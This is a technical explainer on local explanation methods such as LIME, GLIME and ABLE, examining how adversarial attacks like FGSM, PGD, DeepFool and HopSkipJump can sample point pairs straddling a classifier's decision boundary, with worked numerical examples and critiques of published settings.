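# Using adversarial attacks to sample points near decision boundaries for local explanations

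## Local explanations, decision boundaries and adversarial attacks

In machine learning, a local explanation describes why a model gave a particular output for a particular input. It is usually a short list of input features, each with a number for how much it mattered. People want these explanations because neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees have too many parameters for anyone to trace a prediction by hand.

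One popular family of methods explains a prediction by experiment. An algorithm makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model being explained (the target model) on each copy, and fits a much simpler model (the surrogate), usually a linear one, to the outputs. The surrogate's coefficients serve as the explanation. Because the surrogate is fitted only to the altered copies, a poor choice of copies gives a poor explanation. Most methods make the copies by adding random noise. A newer proposal is to make them with adversarial attacks, which are algorithms designed to make classifiers fail.

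### The decision boundary

A bank might use a classifier that takes an applicant's yearly income and existing debt, both in thousands of euros, and outputs the probability that the applicant will repay. The bank lends when the probability is above 0.5. If we plot applicants with income on the horizontal axis and debt on the vertical axis, the points where the probability is exactly 0.5 form a curve. This curve is the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes. With more than two features, the curve becomes a surface.

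Take an applicant with an income of 40 and debts of 20, whom the model turns down. Suppose that in this part of the plane the boundary is the straight line income − 2 × debt = 10. The applicant scores 0 on the left-hand side and so falls 10 short. Another 10 thousand of income would secure the loan, and so would 5 thousand less debt. The shortest way across is a mixture, 2 thousand more income and 4 thousand less debt, a distance of about 4.5. That direction, perpendicular to the line, is the boundary normal. Its components are in the ratio 1 to −2, so near this applicant a thousand of debt counts twice as much as a thousand of income, and in the opposite direction. (The ratio depends on the units, which is why people usually rescale the features before they compare them.)

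Real models have curved decision boundaries. Among applicants who earn more than 150 thousand, the same boundary might run parallel to the income axis, so that more income no longer helps and the normal points along the debt axis. A local explanation for those applicants should therefore differ from the one for the applicant above.

### How LIME works

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the best-known method of this kind, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). For an input x, LIME works as follows.

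1. Draw a few thousand perturbed points z.
2. Query the target model on each. A query is one evaluation of the model on one input, and here it yields f(z), the probability of the class in question.
3. Give each point the weight exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ, the kernel width, sets how fast the weight falls off. A point at distance σ weighs 0.37, and a point at twice that distance weighs 0.02.
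4. Fit a linear model g that makes the weighted sum of (f(z) − g(z))² small while using few features.
5. Read the coefficients of g as the explanation.

The method creates perturbed points by leaving some words out of a document or greying out some patches of similar pixels (super-pixels) in an image. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. For one post, the explanation put its weight on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class, so the classifier had learned a quirk of the message headers that the accuracy figure did not reveal.

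According to its documentation, the LIME package requires a function that outputs class probabilities for tabular data, and by default it fits a ridge regression (a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients) to 5,000 points. The regression therefore fits probabilities, not only labels, and a coefficient can be read as a change in probability. A tutorial notebook for the package on nbviewer checks one such coefficient by hand. A random forest had classified a mushroom as poisonous, and the regression attributed about a quarter of the probability to its foul odour. Replacing the odour with the other possible values, in proportion to their frequency, lowered the probability from 1.0 to 0.77, a drop close to the regression's estimate.

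If the bank's model refuses every perturbed applicant, the labels are all the same, so a surrogate fitted to labels has nothing to separate. The probabilities may still rise from 0.20 to 0.35 as debt falls, and LIME can fit that slope, which its critics sometimes overlook. LIME lacks a signal only when the probabilities are flat too, such as when the model outputs 0.001 for everybody in the neighbourhood.

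The LIME package samples perturbed points around the applicant only if the user switches on `sample_around_instance`. With that option off and numerical features left continuous, it draws the points from a normal distribution centred on the mean of the training data. By default, however, it first divides every numerical feature into quartile bins. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) analyses this default version. For each feature independently, the algorithm picks one of the four bins with equal probability, then draws a value inside the bin from a truncated Gaussian. The surrogate's inputs record only whether each feature fell into the same bin as the applicant's. Each coefficient therefore applies to a condition such as "debt between 15 and 25", and is not directly a component of the boundary normal.

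The sample thus covers the whole range of the training data, whoever the applicant is. *Explainability Fact Sheets*, a 2019 framework for assessing such methods, acknowledges that the sample looks more global than local but says that the distance weights counterbalance this. With the default settings, they do not counterbalance it much. In Garreau and von Luxburg's formula, the weight depends on how many features fall in a different bin from the applicant's. They give the default kernel width for d features as √(0.75d), while the package documentation gives 0.75√d. With these widths, a point that shares no bin with the applicant still has a weight of 0.5 or 0.4 respectively, compared with 1 for a point that shares every bin.

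### Fidelity and stability

Researchers judge a surrogate mostly on how closely it matches the target model and where it does so. Fidelity is how closely the two models' outputs match on a stated set of points, and the score can change completely with the set. Ribeiro and colleagues asked for agreement "in the vicinity of the instance being predicted", which leaves open how large the vicinity is and how to measure agreement. Some researchers count matching class labels, while others compare probabilities. When an input lies far from the boundary, a surrogate can match the target model perfectly around the input and still be wrong about the boundary, because none of the test points are near the boundary.

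Stability is how little the explanation changes when the input or the random seed changes slightly. The usual measure is the Jaccard index of the top few features from two runs, which is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either. Two top-five lists with four features in common score 4/6, or 0.67. Changing the seed tests whether the algorithm drew enough points, while changing the input tests the method and the target model together, and a paper may report either as stability. Neither test measures whether the explanation is right, since a program that printed the same five features for every applicant would get a perfect score.

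### GLIME

Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, traced much of LIME's instability to its weights. With their default image setting of σ = 0.25 and a picture divided into 20 super-pixels, a copy with half of them greyed out gets a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰, and even a copy with one greyed out gets only 10⁻⁷. Only about 2 in 100,000 random draws have at most one super-pixel greyed out. Nearly all samples therefore have almost no effect on the fit, the penalty on large coefficients outweighs the data, and the coefficients shrink towards zero. GLIME instead multiplies the original sampling distribution by the weights, normalises the product, and draws samples from it, counting each one equally. It converges to the same answer as LIME but needs far fewer samples. On ImageNet pictures, LIME's Jaccard index across seeds was still about 0.4 after more than 2,000 samples, whereas the GLIME variants stabilised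 within 200 to 400. One variant, GLIME-Gauss, adds Gaussian noise centred on the input instead of greying out patches.

According to the published formulas, the variant equivalent to LIME keeps each super-pixel with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹⁶) at σ = 0.25. In 400 draws from a picture with 20 super-pixels, the chance of getting even one altered copy is below one in a thousand. If the experiment followed the formula exactly, agreement between seeds at that width is to be expected, because almost every run would contain only unaltered copies. GLIME-Gauss does not have this particular problem, since its noise alters every copy.

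### Noise that is too narrow and noise that is too wide

Critics of random sampling make two complaints that often get merged, although they point in opposite directions.

Noise can be too narrow. Copies scattered around the loan applicant with a standard deviation of a few hundred euros in each feature are practically all refusals, because the boundary is 4,500 euros away. *ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this problem with a surrogate that assigns the right class to every point in the neighbourhood, although its dividing line runs at an angle to the real boundary. Many other lines would classify those points equally well.

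Sampling noise can also be too wide. In *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) trained a random forest on a standard toy dataset of two interlocking half-moons and ran LIME on three points scattered across it. The forest's boundary had a different direction near each point, yet LIME's three lines had similar slopes, roughly that of the best single line through the whole dataset. Their fidelity to the forest was clearly worse in small circles around the points than in large ones. LIME had described the global boundary rather than the local one near each point. Wide sampling does have the advantage that it nearly always produces points from both classes.

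Khadka and colleagues argue that LIME samples mainly near the input and so misses the decision boundary when it is far away. This criticism fits LIME when sampling around the instance is switched on, and GLIME-Gauss with a small σ, but it is hard to reconcile with LIME's default for tabular data, which samples across all the training data. They also describe GLIME as favouring regions near the decision boundary, but its distributions favour points near the input, regardless of where the boundary is.

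Tuning the kernel width helps only partly. When Laugel and colleagues narrowed LIME's kernel on the half-moons dataset, the fitted line turned towards the direction of the local boundary but did not reach it. The problem is worst when the input is far from a curved boundary, because a cloud of samples wide enough to reach the nearest part of the boundary also takes in other parts, and the linear fit averages over them. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) say that the perturbation distribution determines which neighbourhood counts as local. They want authors to report it, which seems reasonable given the confusion over what LIME does by default.

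Laugel and colleagues went further and stopped centring the sample on the input. Their method first looks for the boundary by drawing random points in a sphere around the input and enlarging the sphere until some point gets a different class. It then samples around that point. The search tries all directions alike, but researchers studying the security of classifiers had already developed algorithms that look for a nearby point of another class in a more directed way.

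### Adversarial attacks

An adversarial example is an input x + δ that someone has made by altering x slightly so that the classifier changes its prediction. Here δ is small and f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), where f now stands for the predicted class. The loan application that reports an income of 42.1 and debts of 15.9 is an adversarial example because the model now approves it. An adversarial attack is an algorithm that looks for such a δ. Researchers use attacks to measure robustness, and a classifier is fragile if a tiny δ is enough to change the prediction for most inputs.

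An untargeted attack succeeds with any change of class, while a targeted attack must reach a class chosen in advance. *Back in Black*, a 2021 comparison of attacks, expresses both goals as a difference of class scores. For an untargeted attack, the difference is the highest score among the other classes minus the score of the original class. For a targeted attack, it is the score of the chosen class minus the highest score among the rest. The attack has succeeded when the difference is positive, and the input lies on a decision boundary when the difference is zero. If a bank's model can only approve or refuse applicants, it has two classes and the two goals are the same. The goals differ if the model can also refer an applicant to a human officer, because an untargeted attack on a refusal may then end in a referral instead of an approval.

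Attacks also differ in how much access to the target model they need. With white-box access, the attacker can compute the model's gradients, which show how a small change in each feature would change the output. With label-only access, the attacker sees only the predicted class for each input. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) introduces an attack for the label-only setting, in untargeted and targeted forms. LIME falls between the two levels of access, since it needs probabilities but no gradients.

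For explanation, the point an attack produces is more interesting than what the attack shows about robustness. A successful attack with a small δ produces a point just across the decision boundary, which random noise may fail to do. Khadka and colleagues use this in ABLE (Adversarially Bracketed Local Explanation), which attacks noisy copies of the input, attacks the results again to bring them back across the boundary, and fits a linear classifier to the pairs of points on either side. They present it as the first method to build a local surrogate from such pairs, and KDD, a leading data-mining conference, accepted the paper for 2026.

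Sampling for local explanations is harder than testing robustness. A robustness test can use any point of another class within the permitted distance, even one well past the boundary. A surrogate needs points close to the boundary on both sides, and enough of them spread along the part relevant to the input, to recover the direction of the boundary normal.

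## How gradient attacks produce pairs that straddle the boundary

ABLE attacks each noisy copy twice. The forward attack moves the copy across the decision boundary, and the reverse attack then moves it back. When they use FGSM, PGD or DeepFool, both attacks follow the target model's gradients, so they need white-box access.

### The ABLE algorithm

Khadka and colleagues want to approximate what they call the local decision boundary, the small stretch of the boundary around the point nearest to the input. For a target model with two classes, ABLE works as follows.

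1. Draw a noise vector z with one standard Gaussian value for each feature. If z is longer than a chosen radius r, shrink it to length r. As a formula, the noise is z · min(1, r/‖z‖), where ‖z‖ is the Euclidean length of z. Add it to the input to get a starting point P.
2. Run an adversarial attack from P until the target model's label flips. Call the new point A.
3. Run a second attack from A until the label flips back. Call this point B. Together, A and B form an adversarial pair.
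4. Repeat this for n noisy copies, and run both attacks from the input itself as well.
5. Fit a logistic regression to the pairs, with the target model's labels, and read its coefficients as the explanation.

A logistic regression is a linear classifier that outputs the probability 1/(1 + exp(−(w·x + b))) for one of the two classes. ABLE trains it on the points A and B alone, using the noisy copies only as starting points. Unlike LIME's regression, this surrogate learns from labels. If the noise has already moved P across the boundary, the forward attack crosses it in the opposite direction, so the pair still straddles it.

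Khadka and colleagues standardised the features first, so all distances were in standard deviations. They tried radii from 0.2 to 1.0 and between 50 and 150 noisy copies, and settled on r = 0.2 and n = 150.

With three or more classes, an untargeted reverse attack may not return to the starting point's class. If the bank's model can also return a referral, a forward attack may turn a refusal into an approval and the reverse attack may turn that into a referral, leaving a pair with no refusal. Khadka and colleagues therefore keep the forward attack untargeted but target the reverse attack at the starting point's class.

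ABLE also replaces the logistic regression surrogate with its multi-class form, softmax regression, which has a weight vector and an intercept for each class. The probability of class c is exp(w_c·x + b_c) divided by the sum of the same expression over all classes. The normal of the boundary between refusals and approvals is the difference between those two classes' weight vectors, so the weights of a single class do not describe a boundary. One set of pairs can also straddle several boundaries, since one forward attack may end in a referral and the next in an approval.

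### The starting points lie on a sphere

With more than a few features, the first step places nearly all the starting points on a sphere around the input. Khadka and colleagues call the noise in this step bounded Gaussian noise, which suggests that the points are densest near the input. Their Adult Income dataset, used to predict a person's income bracket, has 14 features. A standard Gaussian vector in 14 dimensions has a typical length of about √14, or 3.7, nearly 19 times the radius of 0.2. Its squared length follows a chi-squared distribution with 14 degrees of freedom, so the chance of a vector shorter than 0.2 is about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁶. The algorithm therefore cuts practically every vector to a length of exactly 0.2.

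Even at r = 1.0, the largest radius tested, only about one vector in a million would not be cut. With the six features of the Car Evaluation dataset, still only about one in 760,000 would not be cut at r = 0.2.

This does little harm. A Gaussian has no preferred direction, so the points spread evenly over the sphere. A uniformly filled ball would not look very different, because in 14 dimensions half of its volume lies in the outermost 5% of the radius. But r is now the starting points' distance from the input, not just an upper limit on it. The noise also barely brings them closer to the boundary. In 14 dimensions, a starting point's distance to a flat boundary typically differs from the input's by about 0.2/√14, or 0.05. If the input is 0.6 away from the boundary, nearly all the starting points are also about 0.6 away, and the attacks have to cover that distance.

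### FGSM and PGD

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), crosses the boundary in a single step. It uses the gradient of the loss J(x, y), the quantity that training tries to make small, which is high when the model gives class y a low probability. In an untargeted attack, y is the class that the model currently predicts, and the attack raises the loss:

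x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

The sign function turns each component of the gradient into +1, −1 or 0, so each feature moves up or down by exactly ε unless its gradient is zero. ε is the budget, the most any single feature may change. In a targeted attack, y is the desired class, and the attack subtracts the step instead of adding it.

The sign comes from an argument about linear models. If a model has weights w, a perturbation η changes its score by w·η. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) recounts the argument that, when no feature may change by more than ε, the perturbation ε · sign(w) raises the score most. The score then rises by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which can be a large increase when there are many features, even if every weight is small. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* proposes that neural networks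 are linear enough for the same step to work on them.

The step often does work. In one of that paper's tests, a maxout network (a type of neural network) misclassified 89.4% of the FGSM examples, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Although high confidence in the wrong class makes the attack more impressive to a security researcher, it suggests that the examples are far from the boundary, because the model's confidence is about 50% near the boundary between two classes.

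*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an input and its FGSM example generally lie in different linear regions of the network, whereas the linear argument assumes they share one. It also found significantly more non-linearity along the FGSM direction than along a random one. The gradient at the starting point is therefore an unreliable guide to where a long step will end.

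Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

x_next = Π(x_now + α · sign(∇ₓJ(x_now, y)))

Here α is the size of one step, and Π is the projection, which returns the point to the permitted region around its start whenever a step takes it outside. When the budget limits the change in each feature, the projection clips every feature's total change to between −ε and +ε. Because PGD recomputes the gradient after every step, it can follow a bend that FGSM would miss.

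ABLE takes both attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), an open-source library. Plain PGD keeps raising the loss after the label flips, and the ART documentation lists no setting that ends the run there. Khadka and colleagues instead describe the forward PGD attack as a minimal perturbation that continues until the label flips. By default, ART's PGD takes up to 100 steps of size 0.1, so with a budget of 0.3 it can reach the edge of the permitted region in three steps, with up to 97 steps remaining.

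### DeepFool and etDF

DeepFool looks for the shortest way across. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, started from a linear classifier whose score f(x) = w·x + b is positive for one class and negative for the other. The boundary is flat, so the nearest point on it lies straight along the boundary normal, and one formula gives the step:

step = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖²

The length of this step, |f(x)|/‖w‖, is the distance to the boundary. For a neural network, DeepFool replaces w with the gradient of f at the current point, treating the network as linear for one step. It then takes the step, recomputes the gradient and repeats until the sign of f changes.

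Suppose the boundary is a circle of radius 1 and the score is x₁² + x₂² − 1. DeepFool, which is a version of Newton's method for finding the zeros of a function, starts at (2, 0) and moves along the first axis to 1.25, then to 1.025, then to 1.0003. It approaches the circle very quickly but does not cross it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that this happens often, so they multiply the total perturbation by 1.02. The extra 2%, called the overshoot, puts the final point in this example at 0.98, just inside the circle.

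A model with many classes has a boundary between the current class and each of the others. DeepFool estimates the distance to each boundary by dividing the difference between the two class scores by the length of the difference between their gradients, then steps towards the nearest one. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that, because DeepFool chooses each step greedily, it is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation.

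In Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' experiments, DeepFool's perturbations were nevertheless much smaller than FGSM's. On GoogLeNet, an image classifier, the average perturbation was 0.19% of the length of the image vector for DeepFool and 4.7% for FGSM. On a small network for the CIFAR-10 images, the figures were 3.0% and 13%. These figures exaggerate the difference to expect in ABLE, which sets FGSM's budget separately for every starting point. The experiments used one budget for a whole dataset, the smallest that fooled the network on 90% of the images, so FGSM perturbed most images more than necessary. They also measured Euclidean length, which DeepFool tries to minimise and FGSM does not.

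The original DeepFool cannot aim at a chosen class, as the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) points out, but ABLE's reverse attack has to do so when there are more than two classes. *Extending Adversarial Attacks to Produce Adversarial Class Probability Distributions* (2020) gives a targeted version that uses the same step but always takes it towards the boundary with the target class, even if another boundary is nearer.

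*Tailoring adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for targeted class manipulation* (Labib, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) builds on this idea with Enhanced Targeted DeepFool (etDF), the variant that ABLE uses. etDF runs until the model predicts the target class. Each step needs the gradients of only two classes, while the original DeepFool goes through all of them, so etDF takes much less computation on a model with a thousand classes.

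They also added a minimum confidence, because a plain DeepFool attack usually leaves the model unsure. The attack continues past the boundary until the model gives the target class at least a chosen probability, 95% in their main tests. This requires a larger perturbation. On ImageNet pictures, a 90% threshold raised the average confidence from 0.35 to 0.94 and the average perturbation from 1.44 to 2.03 on their scale, an increase of about 40%.

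Such a threshold is counterproductive for locating the boundary because it is designed to push the point away from it. Khadka and colleagues used the official etDF code and describe it as computing the minimal perturbation, but they do not state the threshold. They also do not explain how they chose a target for the forward attack, which is supposed to be untargeted. There is only one possible target when there are two classes, but there are six in their Covertype dataset, which has seven types of forest cover.

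### Why FGSM and PGD need a growing budget

FGSM and PGD are fixed-budget attacks. They raise the loss within a perturbation budget that the user sets, without measuring the distance to the boundary. If the budget is too small, the label stays the same, and if it is too large, the point can land deep inside the other class. DeepFool and the label-only HopSkipJump are minimum-norm attacks. DeepFool sets its step length from the estimated distance to the boundary, so the user doesn't have to choose a budget.

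For the fixed-budget attacks, ABLE therefore starts with the library's default budget and, if the label does not flip, raises the budget in steps of 0.1 until the attack succeeds.

Khadka and colleagues call the default budget conservative. According to the ART documentation, it is 0.3 for both FGSM and PGD, and by default the limit applies to each feature separately. An FGSM step with this budget moves every standardised feature by 0.3 standard deviations. The step's Euclidean length is 0.3 × √14, or 1.12, on Adult Income, which has 14 features, and 2.2 on Covertype, which has 54. Both lengths are much greater than the distance from the input to the starting points, which is 0.2.

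The rule can raise the budget but never lower it, which mainly affects the reverse attack. The forward attack usually ends fairly close to the boundary, so a much smaller budget might be enough to cross back, but the reverse attack's first attempt uses 0.3. An FGSM pair on Adult Income will therefore be at least 1.12 wide, unless some gradient components are exactly zero or the library clips the result to a permitted range. PGD can produce a narrower pair if the loss peaks inside the permitted region, though it is not designed to.

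These widths assume that Khadka and colleagues kept the library's default way of measuring the budget, which they do not specify. If they switched to Euclidean length, an FGSM reverse step would be at least 0.3 long, still more than the radius. They write that the pairs bracket the boundary tightly, but their tables cover fidelity, stability and running time, not pair widths.

Raising the budget also does not guarantee that the attack will succeed. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues observed that FGSM failed to change the label of some images even with a very large ε. FGSM fixes its direction at the start, so a larger budget only moves the point further along the same line, which may never enter the region of another class. PGD can change direction on the way, so it is less likely to fail like this. With FGSM, the loop that raises the budget therefore needs an upper limit, which the description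 of ABLE does not mention.

Attack libraries can search the budget more finely. ART has an option for FGSM, off by default, that increases the budget in small steps up to a maximum and returns the first success. With the default step size, it would start at 0.1 instead of 0.3. Foolbox, another library, can run a binary search over the budget, with 20 steps by default, according to its documentation page *Gradient-based attacks*. Twenty halvings would narrow an interval of 0.3 to less than a millionth.

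### An example with three features

Suppose a linear target model has three standardised features, weights (3, 1, 0.1) and no intercept. The input (0.5, 0.4, 0.5) has a score of 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.95, and the label changes at 0. To keep the arithmetic short, the attacks start at the input itself, without noise.

The weight vector has length √10.01, or about 3.16, so the boundary is 1.95/3.16 = 0.616 away. DeepFool multiplies the weights by −1.95/10.01 to get a step of about (−0.584, −0.195, −0.019), which moves the point exactly to the boundary. The 2% overshoot then moves it 0.012 past.

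FGSM lowers all three features by the same amount because all three weights are positive. Each unit of budget lowers the score by 3 + 1 + 0.1 = 4.1, so the attack needs a budget of 1.95/4.1 = 0.476. Under ABLE's rule, the first budget is 0.3, which leaves the score at 0.72, and the next is 0.4, which leaves it at 0.31. The attack succeeds at 0.5, where the point is (0, −0.1, 0) and the score is −0.10. FGSM moves the point 0.87 in Euclidean distance, about 40% further than necessary. It moves the third feature as far as the first, although the first has thirty times the weight.

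A budget of 0.1/4.1 = 0.024 would be enough for the reverse attack, but the rule starts at 0.3, so the attack lands at (0.3, 0.2, 0.3) with a score of 1.13. The pair width is 0.3 × √3 = 0.52, compared with ABLE's chosen radius of 0.2. One point is 0.03 from the boundary and the other is 0.36 from it. PGD produces the same pair here because the gradient of a linear model's loss has the same signs everywhere, so the short steps add up to the long one.

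| Attack in both directions | Score at A | Score at B | Pair width |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM or PGD, budget from 0.3 upwards | −0.10 | 1.13 | 0.52 |
| FGSM, budget from 0.1 upwards | −0.10 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| DeepFool, 2% overshoot | −0.039 | 0.0008 | 0.013 |
| etDF, 95% minimum confidence | −2.94 or lower | 2.94 or higher | 1.86 or more |

The last row assumes that the model converts its score to a probability with the logistic function, so 95% confidence corresponds to a score of 2.94 or −2.94. Each point of the pair is then at least 0.93 from the boundary, further than the input was. The same family of attacks can produce either the narrowest or the widest pair in the table, depending on one setting.

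Starting FGSM with a lower budget cuts the pair width to a third but adds two failed attempts, at budgets of 0.1 and 0.2, before the attack succeeds. This would be an easy change to ABLE.

### Narrowing a pair by bisection

A simpler remedy, bisection, works on pairs from any attack and needs only the target model's labels. The model is queried at the midpoint between A and B. The midpoint replaces A if it has A's label, and replaces B otherwise. Each query halves the distance between the two points while keeping their labels different, so k queries shrink the distance by a factor of 2ᵏ.

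In the example, the midpoint of the FGSM pair has a score of 0.515, so it replaces B. The next two midpoints, which score 0.21 and 0.05, also replace B in turn, reducing the pair width to 0.065. After six queries the width is 0.008, narrower than the DeepFool pair. A binary search over the budget, like the one in Foolbox, gets a similar result but takes more computation, because it reruns the attack at every step, whereas bisection needs one query per halving.

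Bisection could replace the reverse attack. The starting point P and the forward point A already have different labels and are 0.87 apart in the example, so seven queries would find a pair with different labels within 0.007 of each other. Khadka and colleagues describe no such step for ABLE's gradient attacks, although HopSkipJump uses a binary search internally.

If the straight line between the two points crosses the boundary several times, bisection finds one of the crossings, not necessarily the one nearest to the input. With more than two classes, the midpoint may belong to a third class, such as a referral when the two points are a refusal and an approval. The search can count the referral as "not refused" and continue, but the final pair may then straddle the boundary between refusals and referrals.

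Bisection also cannot move a pair along the boundary. The FGSM pair in the example converges to the point (0.024, −0.076, 0.024), which is 0.55 from the boundary point nearest to the input, and further queries do not reduce that distance. This matters little on a flat boundary, where the normal is the same everywhere, but on a curved boundary even a very narrow FGSM pair can sit where the normal differs from that of the stretch Khadka and colleagues set out to describe.

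## How HopSkipJump finds the boundary from labels alone

Many people who need an explanation cannot compute the target model's gradients. A bank that buys credit decisions from another company, for example, may reach the model only through an interface that returns an answer for each applicant. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) attacked two such models, Clarifai's brand and celebrity recognisers for pictures, using only the name each model returned.

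Other models have no useful gradient, even to someone with full access to them. The output of a random forest or a set of boosted trees jumps when a feature crosses a threshold in one of the trees and is constant otherwise. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and gives FGSM, PGD and DeepFool no direction in which to move the input. This is a serious limitation for explanation because tree ensembles remain the dominant models for tabular data, according to *Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025).

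HopSkipJump needs only labels, so it can handle both cases. Khadka and colleagues assume that the target model also returns probabilities, but the HopSkipJump version of ABLE uses them only to measure fidelity. All 18 target models are neural networks, so the experiments do not cover tree ensembles, where a label-only attack would be most useful.

### The algorithm

Brendel and colleagues' Boundary Attack, an earlier label-only method, starts at a point in another class and takes random steps along the decision boundary. It keeps a step only if the new point is closer to the input and still in the other class. On the image classifier ResNet-50, it used about 1.2 million queries per image, while DeepFool used about 7 queries and 37 gradient computations.

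The Boundary Attack discards failed steps, although they also show which side of the boundary a point is on. HopSkipJump, by Chen and colleagues, uses both failed and successful steps. The version that minimises Euclidean distance works as follows.

1. Find any point in another class. An untargeted attack mixes more and more random noise into the input until the label changes. A targeted attack starts from an example of the target class.
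2. Bisect the straight line between this point and the input until the point is very close to the boundary but still in the other class.
3. Query the model at many points a short distance away in random directions. Combine the labels of these probes into an estimate of the boundary normal.
4. Step along the estimate, further into the other class. If the new point is not in the other class, halve the step until it is.
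5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of iterations, and finish with a bisection.

The fourth step moves away from the boundary so that the next bisection approaches it from a better angle and meets it closer to the applicant. In the example, the applicant has an income of 40 and debts of 20, and the boundary is income − 2 × debt = 10. Suppose the attack first reaches the boundary at an income of 50 with unchanged debts, a distance of 10 from the applicant. With the exact normal and the step sizes Chen and colleagues recommend, the next bisection reaches the boundary at a distance of 5.26, and the one after that at 4.72. The shortest possible distance is 4.47.

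### Estimating the boundary normal

The estimate is an average of the probe directions, each with a sign that depends on the returned label:

estimate = (1/B) · Σ φ(x + δu) · u

Here x is the boundary point, B is the number of probes and δ is their distance from x. Each u is a random vector of length 1, with all directions equally likely. φ is +1 if the probe falls in the other class and −1 if it falls in the original class.

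Multiplying by −1 reverses the directions that led back to the original class, so if the boundary is flat, all the signed directions point into the other class. Their components parallel to the boundary cancel on average, leaving only the component along the normal.

For the loan applicant, the nearest boundary point has an income of 42 and debts of 16. Four probes, each one thousand euros long, might give these results.

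| Probe direction (income, debt) | Label | Signed direction |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | approved | (1, 0) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | refused | (−0.6, −0.8) |
| (−0.8, 0.6) | refused | (0.8, −0.6) |
| (−0.8, −0.6) | approved | (−0.8, −0.6) |

The signed directions average (0.1, −0.5). Both components have the right sign, but their ratio is 1 to −5 instead of 1 to −2, so the average points 15 degrees off.

With more features, HopSkipJump needs more probes for the same accuracy. On a flat boundary with d features and B probes, the tangent of the typical error angle is about √(π(d − 1)/(2B)). The table shows the results of this formula for the 14 features of Adult Income, the 54 of Covertype and the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image. It uses the probe counts from HopSkipJump's first, fifth and fiftieth iterations.

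| Features | 100 probes | 224 probes | 707 probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 24° | 17° | 10° |
| 54 | 42° | 31° | 19° |
| 3,072 | 82° | 78° | 69° |

An estimate that is 82 degrees off is almost perpendicular to the true normal. An attack can still use it, because it points slightly in the right direction and later iterations add to the progress, but it would be useless as an explanation.

### Probe length and the baseline

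Bisection always leaves some gap between the point and the boundary. If the probes are much shorter than this gap, they all return the same label, and the estimate of the boundary's normal is an average of random directions. If they are too long, they reach parts of a curved boundary where the normal is different.

Chen and colleagues therefore tie both lengths to D, the distance between the input and the point where the bisection starts. They set the probe length to D/d and stop the bisection when the gap is below D/d^1.5. The gap is then at most 1/√d of the probe length, and a random probe typically moves about that far along the normal. Even when the gap is at this maximum, about one probe in six should cross a flat boundary. With 14 features, the probe length is 7% of D, and six bisection queries narrow the gap to less than 2% of D.

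An appendix to the same paper gives a different formula, which makes the probes ten times as long under the same stopping rule. Chen and colleagues compared this length with others from a hundredth to a hundred times as long on CIFAR-10 images, and found that it gave the estimates closest to the true gradient. With 3,072 pixel values, the longer probes are still very short compared with D, so the factor of ten matters little. With 14 features they would be 71% as long as D, and with six they would be longer than D. Anyone who uses HopSkipJump to explain a model of tabular data should check which length the software uses.

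The second precaution is a baseline, which subtracts the average label φ̄ from every label:

estimate = (1/(B − 1)) · Σ (φ(x + δu) − φ̄) · u

Suppose the bisection had stopped too early, at an income of 42.3 and debts of 15.4. The first, second and fourth probes now return approvals, and the third returns a refusal. The plain average is (0.4, −0.1), which is 49 degrees off. Subtracting the baseline, which is the average label of 0.5, gives each approval a weight of 0.5 and the refusal a weight of −1.5. The estimate becomes (0.53, −0.27), which is 37 degrees off. In general, the estimate with a baseline points from the average refused probe towards the average approved probe.

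### What Chen and colleagues prove

Two of their theorems concern the estimate. As the probe length shrinks to zero, the expected estimate at a boundary point converges to the direction of the true normal. For a positive probe length, the cosine of the angle between the two is at least

1 − 9L²δ²d² / (8‖∇S‖²)

where S is the difference in class scores that is zero on the boundary, ∇S is its gradient at the boundary point, and L limits how fast that gradient can change. The factor d² is the reason for making the probe length proportional to 1/d.

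This bound can be very loose. For the circle with score x₁² + x₂² − 1, a D of 1 and probes of length 1/2, it guarantees only a cosine of at least −0.125, although by symmetry the expected estimate points in exactly the right direction. The bound also covers only the average over all possible sets of probes, not the sampling error in the table above. The other theorem on the estimate shows that the baseline reduces the variance when the two labels are unbalanced enough.

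The convergence theorem assumes that the attack has the true gradient, not an estimate. It also assumes two classes, a smooth score whose gradient does not vanish on the boundary, and a step of length D_t · t^(−q), where D_t is the current distance to the input, t is the iteration number and q is strictly between 1/2 and 1. Under these conditions, the line from the input to the boundary point approaches the normal to the boundary, and the difference between 1 and the cosine of the angle between them shrinks at least as fast as t^(q−1).

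In practice, Chen and colleagues use a step of D_t/√t. This corresponds to q = 1/2, just outside the range the theorem covers, but it performed best among the step sizes they compared on CIFAR-10. They do not prove that the complete attack, which uses estimated normals, converges, and a random forest violates the smoothness assumption.

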